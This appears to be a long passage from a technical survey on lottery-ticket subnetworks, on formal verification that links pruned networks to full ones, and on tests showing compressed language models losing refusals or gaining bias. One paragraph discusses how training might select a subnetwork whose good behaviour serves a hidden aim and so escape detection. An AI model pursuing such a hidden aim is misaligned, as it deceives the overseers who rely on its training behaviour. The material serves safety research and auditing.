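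Suppose the target weight w is 0.38 and the products along five paths are 0.81, −0.46, 0.27, −0.93 and 0.58. Keeping the second, third and fifth gives 0.39. Five products have 32 subsets, and each additional product doubles that number and roughly halves the gaps between the available sums. Ten more paths therefore make the approximation about a thousand times finer, and the number of paths needed to approximate a weight to within ε grows only like log(1/ε).

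Errors from different weights accumulate, so each weight must be approximated more precisely when the target network is larger. To match a target of width d and depth l to within an error of ε, the random network has to be wider than the target by a factor that grows like log(dl/ε). It is also twice as deep, because the paths that approximate each weight pass through extra units.

The theorem shows that a suitable subnetwork exists, but it does not describe ordinary training. Its proof constructs the mask from the known weights of a target network, so choosing the mask takes the place of learning the task. Ordinary training changes the weights without deleting any, so the paths that the mask removes would still contribute to a dense network's output.

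The theorem also covers every target network of the given size with bounded weights, so the same random network contains subnetworks that classify correctly and others that get every label wrong. The existence of a subnetwork is no reason to think that training will find it.

### Does training select a subnetwork or build one?

Frankle and Carbin also conjectured, but did not test, that stochastic gradient descent finds and trains a well-initialized subnetwork, and that dense networks are easier to train because they contain more candidates. This would explain why extra parameters help, since each additional weight doubles the number of possible subnetworks.

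Some AI safety researchers have discussed a more radical reading, in which the subnetwork already does roughly the right thing at initialization and training merely strengthens it while weakening the others. The difference matters for how unwanted goals might arise. A system could behave well during training because good behaviour serves some other aim. If a subnetwork with such an aim is present among the random weights and scores as well as the alternatives, training could select it without the aim having to develop, so watching for the aim to form gradually would be of little use. If training instead builds its mechanisms step by step, partial versions may be detectable, and developers might be able to change the training before they are complete.

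One variant of this reading relies on the kernel regime described earlier instead of subnetworks. In that regime, training picks one of the functions available close to the starting point, so "selection" is a fair description. The term fits less well once a network learns new features, as practical networks do.

The untrained masks are the best evidence for selection among subnetworks, since they show that useful structure exists before training. But their CIFAR-10 accuracy of 41 percent is far below the 90 percent or so that trained networks reach, and searching for a mask is a way of fitting the data. The evidence would be stronger if masks found by searching an untrained network kept nearly the same weights as masks found by training it, but none of the experiments described here establishes this.

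Several results are evidence against the idea that a network contains a ready-made subnetwork at initialization, at least in larger networks. If it did, rewinding to initialization should have worked, but ResNet-50 first needed several passes through the data as a dense network. New random weights should also have done worse than the original ones under the same mask, but at ordinary learning rates they did about equally well. The sign experiments are further evidence against the idea, because a single mask and set of signs worked with newly drawn weights. The width experiments are harder to reconcile with the idea that training strengthens a small subnetwork and suppresses the rest.

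In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) trained networks with a few dozen hidden units to evaluate logical formulas. Each formula is true if at least one of its clauses is true, and each clause is true if all four of its variables are. This design lets researchers calculate how strongly each hidden unit responds to each variable. In a trained network, a unit that contributes evidence for a clause responds positively to all four of that clause's variables, while a unit that contributes evidence against it responds positively to one and negatively to the other three. Bebchuk and Shavit call these patterns codes.

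In tickets rewound to initialization, 69 percent of the places that ended up with a code were at most one wrong sign away from it before retraining, compared with 55 percent for random masks of the same size. Many other patterns that began close to a code did not become one during training, mainly in units where several patterns competed for the same weights. Codes also formed in places that had not looked promising early on.

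In this model, training first selects among rough beginnings and then builds on them. Bebchuk and Shavit stress that we don't know whether the same is true of large networks. All of these experiments measure how well a network classifies or evaluates formulas. They give no evidence that a random network contains anything like a goal, fully or partly formed, but they don't rule it out.

### A ticket is a new network

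A lottery ticket combines a dense network's early weights with a mask that usually comes from training that network. Retraining the ticket produces a new network. The lottery ticket hypothesis is about how accurate this new network becomes, not which weights are responsible for the dense network's performance.

In one run of the toy model, the dense network was 97.8 percent accurate. Keeping only the quarter of the first-layer weights that the mask selected, at their trained values, lowered accuracy to 72.5 percent, so the dense network had been relying on weights outside the mask. Applying the same mask to the initial random weights gave 85.6 percent accuracy before retraining, because removing the other weights created codes that the dense network lacked at initialization. Retraining raised accuracy to 96.3 percent, and some codes were in different places than in the dense network.

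Across repeated runs with a milder mask, which kept half of the first-layer weights, tickets rewound to initialization were almost as accurate as the dense network (76.7 against 77.1 percent). They reproduced 53 percent of the dense network's codes in the same hidden units, compared with 20 percent for random masks. The tickets therefore shared much of the dense network's structure, but a unit-by-unit map of a ticket would have missed nearly half of the dense network's codes. The overlap is greater if matching codes can be in different units, so claims about which patterns a network uses are safer to transfer from a ticket to the dense network than claims about which units encode them.

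In image classifiers, a retrained ticket seems to be most similar to the pruned network that supplied its mask. Paul and colleagues describe an experiment by Evci and colleagues (2022) in which a retrained ticket was linearly connected to that pruned network and computed a similar function. The ticket is less closely connected to the dense network. In Paul and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet, each successful round of pruning produced a network linearly connected to the one before, but an error barrier separated the first of these networks from the sparsest. Small changes had added up over the rounds while accuracy stayed the same.

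A safety finding about a ticket is therefore a finding about a separately trained network. To apply it to the dense network, researchers would have to test that network too, or prove a limit on how much the two can differ.

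## Formal proofs that link a smaller network to the full one

Formal verification means trying to prove that a network gives an acceptable output for every input in a stated set, not just the inputs someone thought to test. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) treats this as a search for an input that meets a condition P and leads to an output that meets a condition Q. P describes the inputs of interest, and Q describes the unwanted outputs. If the verifier (the program that does the search) proves that no such input exists, the network has the desired property. Otherwise, the verifier may find such an input, called a counterexample.

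Applying a proof about a small network to the full one takes a second proof, which links the two.

### Why the cost rises with size

For a fixed pattern of on and off ReLU units, a network's output is linear in its input, and standard methods quickly find the worst input that produces that pattern. But if k units can switch on or off as the input varies within the allowed set, there are up to 2ᵏ patterns. A network with 24 such units has up to 16.8 million patterns, and one with 300 has up to about 10⁹⁰.

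Verifiers avoid checking most of these. They calculate a range for each unit's signal, which often shows that the unit stays on or off for the whole input set. They also replace a unit's exact response with a looser region that is easier to search. If the looser problem contains no failure, neither does the real one, but the looser problem can contain failures that the real network does not have. Exact verification is still NP-complete, even for simple networks and properties, and the known exact methods take exponentially longer in the worst case as networks grow.

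### Merging units into a network with a higher output

Suppose the property to prove is that a network's single output never exceeds some limit. Elboher and colleagues use a technique called abstraction, which merges units to build a smaller network whose output is at least as high as the original's on every input. If the smaller network never exceeds the limit, the full one doesn't either.

An example adapted from Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, has two inputs between 0 and 1 and two hidden units. R stands for ReLU:

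output = 2·R(x1 − x2 + 1) + R(4x1 − 3x2 + 2)

The output rises whenever either unit's signal rises. To merge the units, take the larger of the two weights for each input and the larger of the two constants, then add the weights on the outgoing connections:

merged output = 3·R(4x1 − x2 + 2)

The inputs are never negative, so the merged unit's signal is at least as large as each original signal. For example, on the input (1, 1), the merged network outputs 15 and the original outputs 5.

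The highest output of the merged network is 18, on the input (1, 0). This proves that the original never exceeds 20. If the limit is 12, the verifier returns (1, 0) as a counterexample. The original outputs only 10 on this input, so the merging has produced a spurious counterexample. The method then refines the small network by undoing some of the merging and runs the verifier again. In larger networks, where one merged unit can replace dozens, Elboher and colleagues split off the unit that the merging seems to have distorted most on that input. The process always ends, because in the worst case it restores the original network.

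Liu and colleagues also found a sound way to delete a unit, which they call freezing. If raising the unit's signal raises the output, they replace the signal with the highest value it can take. The first unit above never exceeds 2, so freezing it gives 4 + R(4x1 − 3x2 + 2). This expression has a maximum of 10, which proves the limit of 12 without any refinement.

Ordinary pruning would set the first unit's signal to zero. The pruned network's output would then never exceed 6, so a verifier could correctly prove that it stays below 7. That bound fails for the full network on the input (1, 0).

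A unit in a real network can raise the output through one connection and lower it through another, so Elboher and colleagues first replace each unit with up to four copies, each of which pushes the output in only one direction. Merging these copies can then shrink each hidden layer to at most four units.

The abstraction method was tested on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks, each with 300 hidden units, that advise an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. With a limit of 20 hours per problem, the verifier Marabou solved 35 of 90 problems by itself and 58 with abstraction. On the problems that both versions solved, abstraction reduced the median time from 63,671 seconds to 1,045.

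The abstract networks that settled these problems averaged 385 units, counting inputs and outputs, compared with 310 in the originals. The initial copying made them larger, but they were still easier to verify, presumably because many units stayed merged. On 900 problems about whether small input changes could alter the advice, the abstract networks averaged 104 units, and the median time fell from 15 seconds to 0.03. However, abstraction solved only 805 of these problems, compared with 893 for Marabou alone. Liu and colleagues report that their later method is 11.6 to 26.6 times faster than this one.

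The result also holds for the full network because the small one is built for one property of that specific network. The small network gives an upper limit on one of the full network's outputs but little other information about it. Its units are artificial combinations, so it would be a poor choice for studying how the full network works.

### Checking the link itself

Verifiers can have bugs, so some produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. But such a proof covers only the network that the verifier examined. With abstraction, it would not show that the merging was done correctly.

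*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes a proof in two parts. The first shows that the small network has the property. The second shows that for every input in the set, the small network's range of possible outputs contains the full network's output.

This version calculates the lowest and highest value of each removed unit's signal, multiplies them by the unit's outgoing weights, and adds the resulting range to the next layer, so the small network outputs a range. In the paper's example, two of the three removed units have a signal of 0. The third has a signal between 0.09 and 0.11 and an outgoing weight of −5, so together the three contribute between −0.55 and −0.45. A checker can repeat this calculation for each layer without knowing how the verifier chose which units to remove.

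An error later in the same example shows why such a check is useful, since a proof that relied on the incorrect range could be wrong. The paper gives the final output range as −0.05 to 0.45, but its own figures add up to the wider range of −0.25 to 0.65. The mistake comes from multiplying a range by a negative number without swapping its ends.

The scheme is at an early stage. The paper sets out the proof rules and leaves the implementation and evaluation to future work.

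### A limit on the difference between two networks

The second way to link two networks works for any small network, including a pruned one, whose outputs stay close enough to the full network's. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove this for classifiers in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, a paper mainly about verification on special-purpose hardware.

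A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. Its margin on an input is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class, so a positive margin means a correct answer. Suppose that on every input in a set, each score of the pruned network is within τ of the full network's. This is a residual bound. Going from the pruned network to the full one can lower the correct class's score by at most τ and raise the best competitor's by at most τ. So for every input in the set,

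pruned margin − 2τ ≤ full margin ≤ pruned margin + 2τ

The same holds for the lowest margin over the whole set. If a verifier proves that the pruned network's margin is at least 1.4 on every input in the set, and τ is 0.5, the full network's margin is at least 1.4 − 1.0 = 0.4, so it classifies every input in the set correctly. If τ is 0.8, the lower bound is 1.4 − 1.6 = −0.2, which doesn't prove that the full network is correct on every input, though it may be.

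Failures can carry over too. If the pruned network has a margin of −1.8 on some input and τ is 0.8, the full network's margin on that input is at most −0.2, so it also gets the input wrong. The inequality is symmetric, so a proof for the full network can also cover its pruned copy.

This also bounds the number of images in a test set on which the full network is robust. Suppose the input set around each of 100 test images contains all small changes to that image. If the pruned network's proven margin exceeds 2τ for 70 images, and it fails on 10 others by enough that the full network must fail too, then the full network is robust on at least 70 images and at most 90.

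### How large τ gets

Li and colleagues derive a formula for τ from the weights of the two networks:

τ ≤ sum over layers l of ‖ΔW(l)‖ × H(l−1) × ‖W′(l+1)‖ × … × ‖W′(L)‖

Here ΔW(l) is the change that pruning makes to the weights of layer l, and H(l−1) is an upper limit on the size of the signals entering that layer in the full network. The size of ΔW(l) times H(l−1) limits the new error at that layer. The later layers, up to the last layer L, can amplify this error, and W′ denotes their pruned weights. The size ‖W‖ of a weight matrix is the largest sum of absolute weights into any one unit. The formula applies to ReLU and other activations that never enlarge the difference between two signals.

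The amplification can be severe. Suppose no input exceeds 1 in size, there are no constants, and the absolute weights into each unit add up to 3.1, of which pruning removes 0.1. If the same sums also limit the signals, the formula gives a τ of 0.1 for one layer, about 2.8 for three layers and about 22,900 for ten. If the weights added up to 1 before pruning and 0.9 after, τ for ten layers would be only 0.65, although the margins would probably be small too.

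The true difference can be far smaller, because errors partly cancel and the worst cases at different layers rarely coincide, but the formula doesn't account for this. An experiment in the same paper shows that loose limits can greatly reduce how much a verifier proves. On a small ReLU network with two inputs, exact verifiers proved that 92 of 100 test points were robust to changes of up to 0.3 per input. MaxSens, which uses looser limits, proved only 9.

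Li and colleagues report no values of τ from their experiments, so it is unclear how often a proof about a pruned network would hold for the full one in practice. Heavy pruning makes the small network easier to verify but tends to raise τ, and some networks may have no useful compromise between the two.

Retraining can make this worse, because ΔW includes every change to the surviving weights. The formula also compares weights position by position, so it can give a large τ for two networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units. It therefore works better for lightly pruned or quantized copies than for lottery tickets and students.

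### Comparing the two networks directly

A verifier can also check the difference directly by running both networks on the same input, subtracting their scores and checking whether the result can ever exceed τ. This avoids most of the slack in the formula, but the combined network contains the units of both, so the search is usually harder than verifying one property of the full network. It could still be worthwhile if researchers then want to prove many properties over the same input set.

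A verifier that calculates each network's output range separately can greatly overestimate how much the two networks differ. Suppose a score ranges from 0 to 10 in each network, but the two scores never differ by more than 0.1 on the same input. Subtracting one range from the other gives a limit of 10. For a pruned or quantized copy, the verifier can get a much tighter limit by tracking the difference between matching units from layer to layer.

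Comparing the margins directly can also help. If pruning raised every score by 5, τ would be at least 5, but the margins would not change.

### Reusing the full network's proof after compression

When a developer compresses a network that has already been verified, much of the original proof may still be valid. Instead of starting again, *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) reuses the reasons why the first search reached dead ends.

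Their verifier splits the problem by assuming that particular units are on or off. When a set of assumptions leads to a contradiction, the verifier removes assumptions until only those needed for the contradiction remain. For example, if no unwanted output is possible when units 1 and 2 are both off, the verifier can skip every on/off pattern in which both are off. In a network with 24 units, a contradiction involving five of them rules out 2¹⁹, or 524,288, patterns.

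For the compressed network, the verifier first checks which of the old conflicts still hold. It then skips the patterns those conflicts rule out and searches the rest. If the search finishes without finding a failure, the proof for the compressed network is complete. The similarity between the two networks affects how long this takes, but not whether the proof is valid.

Li and Li tested this on quantized ACAS Xu networks and measured how many of each proof's conflicts survived. All the conflicts survived in 17.4 percent of the proofs. In another 76.8 percent of the proofs, at least 95 percent of the conflicts survived, and in the rest, at least 90 percent did. The method was on average 14.1 times as fast as starting again, and it resolved more than 34 percent of the previously unresolved cases.

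Pruning did more damage. Li and Li trained eight networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and removed 20 percent of their connections. At least 80 percent of the conflicts survived in 47.2 percent of the proofs, but fewer than 20 percent survived in 16.7 percent of them. The average speedup was 9.2-fold, although three problems took much longer than before.

The speedups are relative to a basic solver that Li and Li built, so they may not apply to the fastest verifiers. The difference between quantization and pruning is also hard to interpret, because the two experiments used different networks and tasks. Still, these conflicts describe which combinations of unit states are possible, so their survival after compression is some evidence that the compressed network works similarly to the full one.

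### Pruned networks with more provable properties

Pruning can also change how many properties a verifier can prove. In *Verifying Local Robustness of Pruned Safety-Critical Networks*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small image classifiers on MNIST and ten to detect frost in satellite images of Mars. They removed between 10 and 80 percent of the weights in the convolutional layers, then retrained each network to about its original accuracy.

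For 100 images per network, they tried to prove that no change of up to ε per pixel alters the network's answer. The verifier had five minutes for each image. The table shows the average number of images for which it found a proof, and the standard deviation across the ten networks.

| Weights removed | MNIST, ε = 0.007 | Mars, ε = 0.0003 | Mars, ε = 0.0009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3 ± 28.9 | 77.3 ± 6.0 | 39.1 ± 11.8 |
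| 40% | 59.7 ± 27.1 | 79.8 ± 3.6 | 35.6 ± 14.8 |
| 70% | 33.6 ± 26.7 | 82.1 ± 2.1 | 39.1 ± 8.5 |
| 80% | 16.6 ± 14.3 | 81.4 ± 4.2 | 37.9 ± 9.7 |

Le and Cao conclude that light pruning is best for MNIST and heavy pruning for the Mars images. The evidence for the MNIST gain is weak, because an increase of about five images could easily be chance when the ten networks differ this much. The gain on the Mars images is clearer at the smallest ε but disappears at the largest. The sharp drop for heavily pruned MNIST networks is much less likely to be chance.

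A higher count may mean that the pruned network is more robust, or only that it is easier to verify within five minutes. The pruned networks also received extra training that the unpruned ones did not.

Each proof covers only the pruned network. To extend a proof to the dense network, Le and Cao would need a residual bound smaller than half the proven margin. A developer who deploys the pruned network doesn't need this bound, because the proof already covers that network.

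### The gap to language models

The fully connected networks in these experiments have at most a few hundred hidden units, and Le and Cao chose their image classifiers to be small enough to verify. Language models have billions of parameters. They also contain attention layers, which multiply signals together, so the merging rule for ReLU units does not apply to them directly.

Stating the property to be proved may be even harder. These verifiers need a mathematical description of the inputs and of the unwanted outputs, such as "each pixel changes by at most 0.007" and "another class gets the highest score". Nobody has such a description of all the ways to ask for help with a nerve agent, or of all the answers that would help. A second network could classify the answers, but the proof would cover only those it classifies as harmful.

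The residual bound itself does not depend on the type of network, and it would be very useful for a language model. A language model scores each possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. If the scores of two models never differ by more than τ, any token's log probability differs by at most 2τ. Up to τ comes from the token's own score, and up to τ from the rescaling that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

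Over 100 tokens, the difference in log-probability is at most 200τ. With τ = 0.01, the two models' probabilities for any given answer of that length differ by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. The same limit applies to any set of such answers, so if the pruned model gave a harmful answer less than once in a million attempts, the full model would do so fewer than 7.4 times in a million.

The bound would have to hold for every prompt in the set and every partial answer to each prompt. Running both models on a sample of prompts can show that τ is too small, but cannot prove that it is large enough. Without such a proof, developers have to rely on behavioural tests of each model.

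## Behavioural tests of pruned and quantized models against their originals

To test a compressed model against its original, researchers run both on the same inputs and compare the answers. A difference shows that some property did not carry over, while agreement is evidence only about inputs similar to those tested. In most of these studies, researchers start with a full model and test which of its properties remain after compression.

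### Errors that pruning adds for particular groups

The early tests used image classifiers. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to tell whether a person is blond. They gradually pruned the smallest weights during training and trained 30 networks at each sparsity to average out chance differences between runs. Removing 95 percent of the weights lowered accuracy only from 94.7 to 93.4 percent. The table shows error rates for several groups, in percent, calculated from the paper's baseline rates and relative changes.

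| Group | Non-blond people labelled blond, dense | Same, pruned | Blond people missed, dense | Same, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.93 | 1.39 | 62.7 | 67.9 |
| Everyone else | 4.12 | 4.38 | 19.1 | 26.8 |
| Young men | 0.81 | 0.85 | 60.5 | 66.0 |
| Older men | 1.12 | 2.26 | 66.9 | 71.5 |

Hooker and colleagues emphasize the first kind of error, which rose by half for men and 6 percent for everyone else. They link this to the training images, of which 0.85 percent show blond men and 14 percent show other blond people. But the second kind of error rose more for everyone else, and total errors rose about a quarter in both groups, so whether pruning harmed men more depends on which kind of error matters more. The difference by age is clearer. Total errors rose 49 percent for older men and 8 percent for younger men.

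The same study lists the images whose most common label differed between the 30 dense and the 30 compressed networks. Pruning 90 percent of the weights changed it for 3,229 images, and 8-bit quantization changed it for about 400. Dense networks are also less accurate on these images. An auditor can inspect the images without first collecting data on anyone's age or sex.

The dense network used as the baseline in such comparisons can itself be biased. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that dense and pruned networks trained on CelebA both amplify bias. It also notes that people find some of the dataset's attributes, such as "pointy nose", hard to judge, which makes measurements of them less reliable.

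### How much pruning a network tolerates

Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, define a network's prune potential as the largest share of its weights that pruning can remove without raising the error by more than half a percentage point. The prune potential depends on the test images. For a ResNet-20, it was 84.9 percent on ordinary CIFAR-10 images but averaged 66.7 percent on images with added noise, blur, fog and similar corruptions. Although a VGG-16 and a wide ResNet both had a potential of 98.0 percent on ordinary images, the VGG-16's fell to 80.9 percent on corrupted ones, while the wide ResNet's fell only to 95.7 percent.

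For some kinds of noise, the share of weights that could be pruned from ResNet-20 without a meaningful loss of accuracy fell almost to zero, although people could still recognize the pictures. Adding nine of the image corruptions to training and retraining recovered much of that share. However, the corruptions held back for testing belonged to the same four broad types, so the improvement may not extend to very different inputs. Liebenwein and colleagues advise against pruning at all if the data may shift in unexpected ways after deployment.

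They also tested whether a pruned network bases its answers on the same evidence as the dense network it came from. For each of 2,000 images, they found the 10 percent of pixels that mattered most to one network and showed only those pixels to the others. Pixels chosen for the dense network were enough for its pruned versions to make confident predictions, but not for a separately trained dense network. Pixels chosen for a pruned network were also enough for the original dense network, until sparsity reached 98 percent, by which point accuracy had already fallen.

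This result is unusually direct support for reasoning from a pruned network to a full one, but it concerns which pixels matter and reveals little about how the network processes them. It also depends on how the pruned networks were produced. Liebenwein and colleagues retrained the surviving weights from their trained values, whereas a lottery ticket's weights are reset to early values before retraining.

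### Capability scores and safety scores

*UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) is one of the broadest comparisons for language models. It applied pruning, quantization and distillation methods to LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and tested the compressed models on more than 40 datasets. The table shows some of the scores as a percentage of the full model's score. For the scores shown, Wanda removed half of the weights. AWQ and GPTQ store each weight in 4 bits and use sample text to limit the resulting error, and SmoothQuant stores both the weights and the internal signals in 8 bits.

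| Model and method | Knowledge | Reasoning | Safety | Fairness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, Wanda | 84 | 40 | 101 | 85 | 95 |
| LLaMA, AWQ | 100 | 87 | 98 | 68 | 96 |
| LLaMA, GPTQ | 100 | 81 | 84 | 77 | 92 |
| LLaMA, SmoothQuant | 97 | 88 | 102 | 70 | 88 |
| Qwen, Wanda | 90 | 79 | 77 | 58 | 108 |
| Qwen, AWQ | 99 | 95 | 93 | 103 | 102 |
| Qwen, GPTQ | 99 | 99 | 87 | 72 | 94 |
| Qwen, SmoothQuant | 100 | 97 | 96 | 67 | 103 |

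After pruning with Wanda, LLaMA lost more than half of its reasoning score but none of its safety score. Qwen kept most of its reasoning score but lost almost a quarter of its safety score. The distilled students kept 72 to 86 percent of their originals' safety scores.

Across 17 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between retained capability and retained safety was −0.04. With so few combinations, the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.5 and 0.5, so a moderate relationship is still possible, but it would be too weak to replace a safety test. The safety score averages resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), refusal of misuse and willingness to answer harmless requests. A compressed model that refuses less of everything can therefore score lower on the first two and higher on the third, leaving its average unchanged.

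### Refusals that disappear while quality holds

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* audits 51 combinations of model and storage format, using six models with at most about 7 billion parameters each. The formats are seven levels of GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, and 4-bit versions made with AWQ and GPTQ. The audit flags a quantized copy as a hidden danger if its quality scores fall by no more than 2 percentage points while its refusal rate on harmful requests falls by at least 10.

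Nine copies met this definition of a hidden danger, including seven of the eleven made with AWQ or GPTQ. The worst was a GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points while its BERTScore, which measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer, rose by 8.5 points. None of the GGUF copies at the 5-bit level or above was a hidden danger. A second AI judge relabelled 11,470 of the answers and agreed with the first on 90 percent, and its labels did not change the classification of any flagged copy.

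A rise of 8.5 points is a sign that something has changed. If developers treated any BERTScore change of more than 2 points, up or down, as suspicious, they would catch four of the nine. The other five had score changes of less than 1.5 points, yet their refusal rates fell by 12 to 23 points.

Examining the models' internal signals did not help much in detecting the drop in refusals. Researchers can often find a direction in these signals that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and is associated with refusing. In every AWQ and GPTQ copy, this direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original's, where 1 means identical, yet a copy could still refuse far less often than the original.

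A simpler screen used the wording of the compressed copies' refusals, such as how varied the opening phrases were. It flagged all nine hidden dangers and one borderline case for direct safety testing, and rated 23 of the 45 copies as low risk. The screen's weights and cutoff were fitted to this set of models, so it needs recalibration before use on other models.

Removing whole layers also reduces refusals. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) reports that small language models refused 66 to 97 percent of unsafe prompts before pruning and 29 to 51 percent after it, depending on the model family. The effect of retraining depends on the data used. The full Qwen model refused 97 percent of unsafe prompts and 51 percent of harmless ones. Retraining the pruned model on a mixture that included safety examples restored both kinds of refusal. After retraining without safety examples, the model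 refused 50 percent of unsafe prompts and 6 percent of harmless ones.

*Jagged Robustness* (2026) found that instruction-following, refusal of severe violations and compliance with deceptive requests change independently under quantization, so refusal is not a single property. The deceptive requests, which were subtler than the severe violations, were a more sensitive test of quantization's effects.

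### Stereotyped answers after pruning

In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) tested three models on 12,148 questions from BBQ, a standard bias test. The text accompanying each question does not contain the answer, so "unknown" is always correct. For example, a question may ask which of two people did something when the text doesn't indicate who. Each model answered every question five times. The table shows results for pruning with Wanda, without retraining.

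| Model | Perplexity: dense | 50% pruned | 70% pruned | Stereotyped answers: dense | 50% pruned | 70% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 8.94 | 13.10 | 67.71 | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.37 | 4.52 | 7.12 | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.44 | 5.66 | 19.40 | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% |

When Mistral was pruned to 50 percent sparsity, its perplexity rose by only 3.5 percent, but the share of its answers that were stereotyped nearly doubled, to well above the 33 percent expected from guessing among three options. Rath and Maliakkal conclude that bias can grow unnoticed when a pruning method preserves language ability.

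The other two models show the opposite pattern at that sparsity. Perplexity rose by 47 percent in Gemma and 28 percent in Phi, but the share of stereotyped answers hardly changed. At 70 percent sparsity, perplexity rose more than enough in all three models to signal a problem. Gemma then chose the stereotyped answer and "unknown" about a third of the time each, which looks more like guessing than prejudice. So perplexity is an unreliable guide to bias in both directions, but only one of the three models supports the claim that bias can worsen while perplexity stays good.

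Rath and Maliakkal (2026) used the same questions in *Quantization Undoes Alignment* to compare quantized copies of Mistral, Phi and Qwen2.5-7B with the full models. They selected the questions on which a full model never gave the stereotyped answer in five attempts, then measured the share on which its quantized copy gave that answer at least once. The share was at most 0.9 percent at 8 bits, 2.2 to 5.6 percent at 4 bits, and 6 to 21 percent at 3 bits.

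This method can only find deterioration, because a question that starts with no stereotyped answers cannot improve. Rerunning the full model with new random seeds would also produce a few stereotyped answers, but the tiny shares at 8 bits suggest that this effect is small, so most of the increase at 3 bits is probably real. On questions that the full models had almost always answered with the stereotype, the share of stereotyped answers instead fell from 96 to 71 percent at 3 bits.

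### How changes cancel in an average

Changes in opposite directions can leave an average exactly where it was. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions before and after quantization, with these results:

| | Biased after | Unbiased after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased before | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Unbiased before | 100 | 600 | 700 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Suppose a model gives biased answers to 300 of 1,000 questions, and pruning or quantizing it makes 100 unbiased answers biased and 100 biased answers unbiased. The bias score stays at 30 percent, although 20 percent of the answers have flipped. The change in the score reflects only the difference between the two kinds of flip, so it gives the minimum number of answers that could have changed. An unchanged score can also hide harm to one group. If half of the questions concern group A and half group B, with 150 biased answers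 each at first, all the new biased answers could concern A and all the corrected ones B. The rate for A would then rise from 30 to 50 percent, while the rate for B would fall from 30 to 10 percent.

*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models of up to 14 billion parameters with 50 quantized copies on 13 bias datasets. Even where the overall bias score did not change significantly, 13 to 14 percent of responses flipped on two datasets, and 21 percent flipped on a third, which uses multi-turn conversations. Some of the flip rates for free-form text are upper bounds, because the classifier that labelled the responses overcounted changes.

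Averages across the models were also misleading. Across all the quantized models, biased answers about short people fell by 1.1 percent and those about men rose by 1.6 percent. In the quantized copies of Qwen2.5-14B, the fall was 10.3 percent and the rise was 7 percent.

Hua and colleagues always took each model's most likely response, so random sampling does not explain the flips. Even a small change in the model can flip a response when two answers are nearly tied. Responses about which the full model was very uncertain flipped 10 to 20 percent of the time, while confident ones flipped less than 2 percent of the time on most datasets. When Hua and colleagues made a model less certain before quantizing it, more responses flipped. A confident answer from the full model is therefore more likely to stay the same after compression, and developers can measure that confidence before compressing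 the model. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

Opposite changes in individual models can also cancel out in a combined result. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), a group of small models had a combined refusal rate on harmless prompts of 18.6 percent at full precision and 19.1 percent at 4 bits, but the rate rose by 22.4 percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

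A lower bias score can simply mean that a model avoids answering. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker, 2026) found that 26 of 50 quantized copies gave fewer biased answers than their originals. Of those 26, 20 also said "unknown" more often when the text contained the answer. In one copy of SmolLM2-1.7B, the rate of biased answers fell by 15 percentage points and the rate of these needless "unknowns" rose by 16, while accuracy stayed near 43 percent. Only 14 of the 50 copies changed in the same direction under all five prompt wordings, so a test with a single prompt may get the direction of the change wrong.

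### Mild compression and targeted pruning

Mild quantization often leaves measured safety close to the original. Hua and colleagues found significant changes in about 2 percent of bias scores when they stored only the weights in 8 bits, compared with 9 to 13 percent for the 4-bit methods. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* reports no significant changes in refusals of harmless prompts at 8 bits. The clearest exceptions at 8 bits are SmoothQuant's low fairness scores and the SmolLM2 copy that avoided answering. In both cases, the method also stored the internal signals in 8 bits, so results for weights alone may not apply.

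Larger and more recent models can be quantized to 4 bits with little change in behaviour, at least on one demanding test. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) asked Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B to continue articles that open with a stereotype. According to an AI judge, the full Qwen model challenged, corrected or declined the stereotype in 86 percent of its answers, and the full Gemma model in 63 percent. Quantizing the models to as low as 4.0 bits per weight changed these shares by −1.1 to +4.4 percentage points. At 2.8 bits and below, the shares fell by 25 to 54 points.

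The lowest-precision copies failed in different ways. One copy of Qwen repeated the prompt in 53 percent of its answers. A version retrained to work with 1-bit weights still wrote answers, but its endorsements of the stereotype rose by 20 points. Tests of refusals and multiple-choice bias don't measure whether a model rebuts a stereotype. Format names can also mislead, since the files labelled "3-bit" in this study stored between 4.0 and 4.3 bits per weight.

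Pruning can make a model safer if the weights to remove are chosen for that purpose. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) scored each weight of Mistral-7B by how much more strongly it was active in unsafe answers than in safe ones. They removed the highest-scoring weights in small steps until about 3 percent of all weights were gone. The rate of unsafe answers to harmful prompts fell from 22.8 to 1.2 percent.

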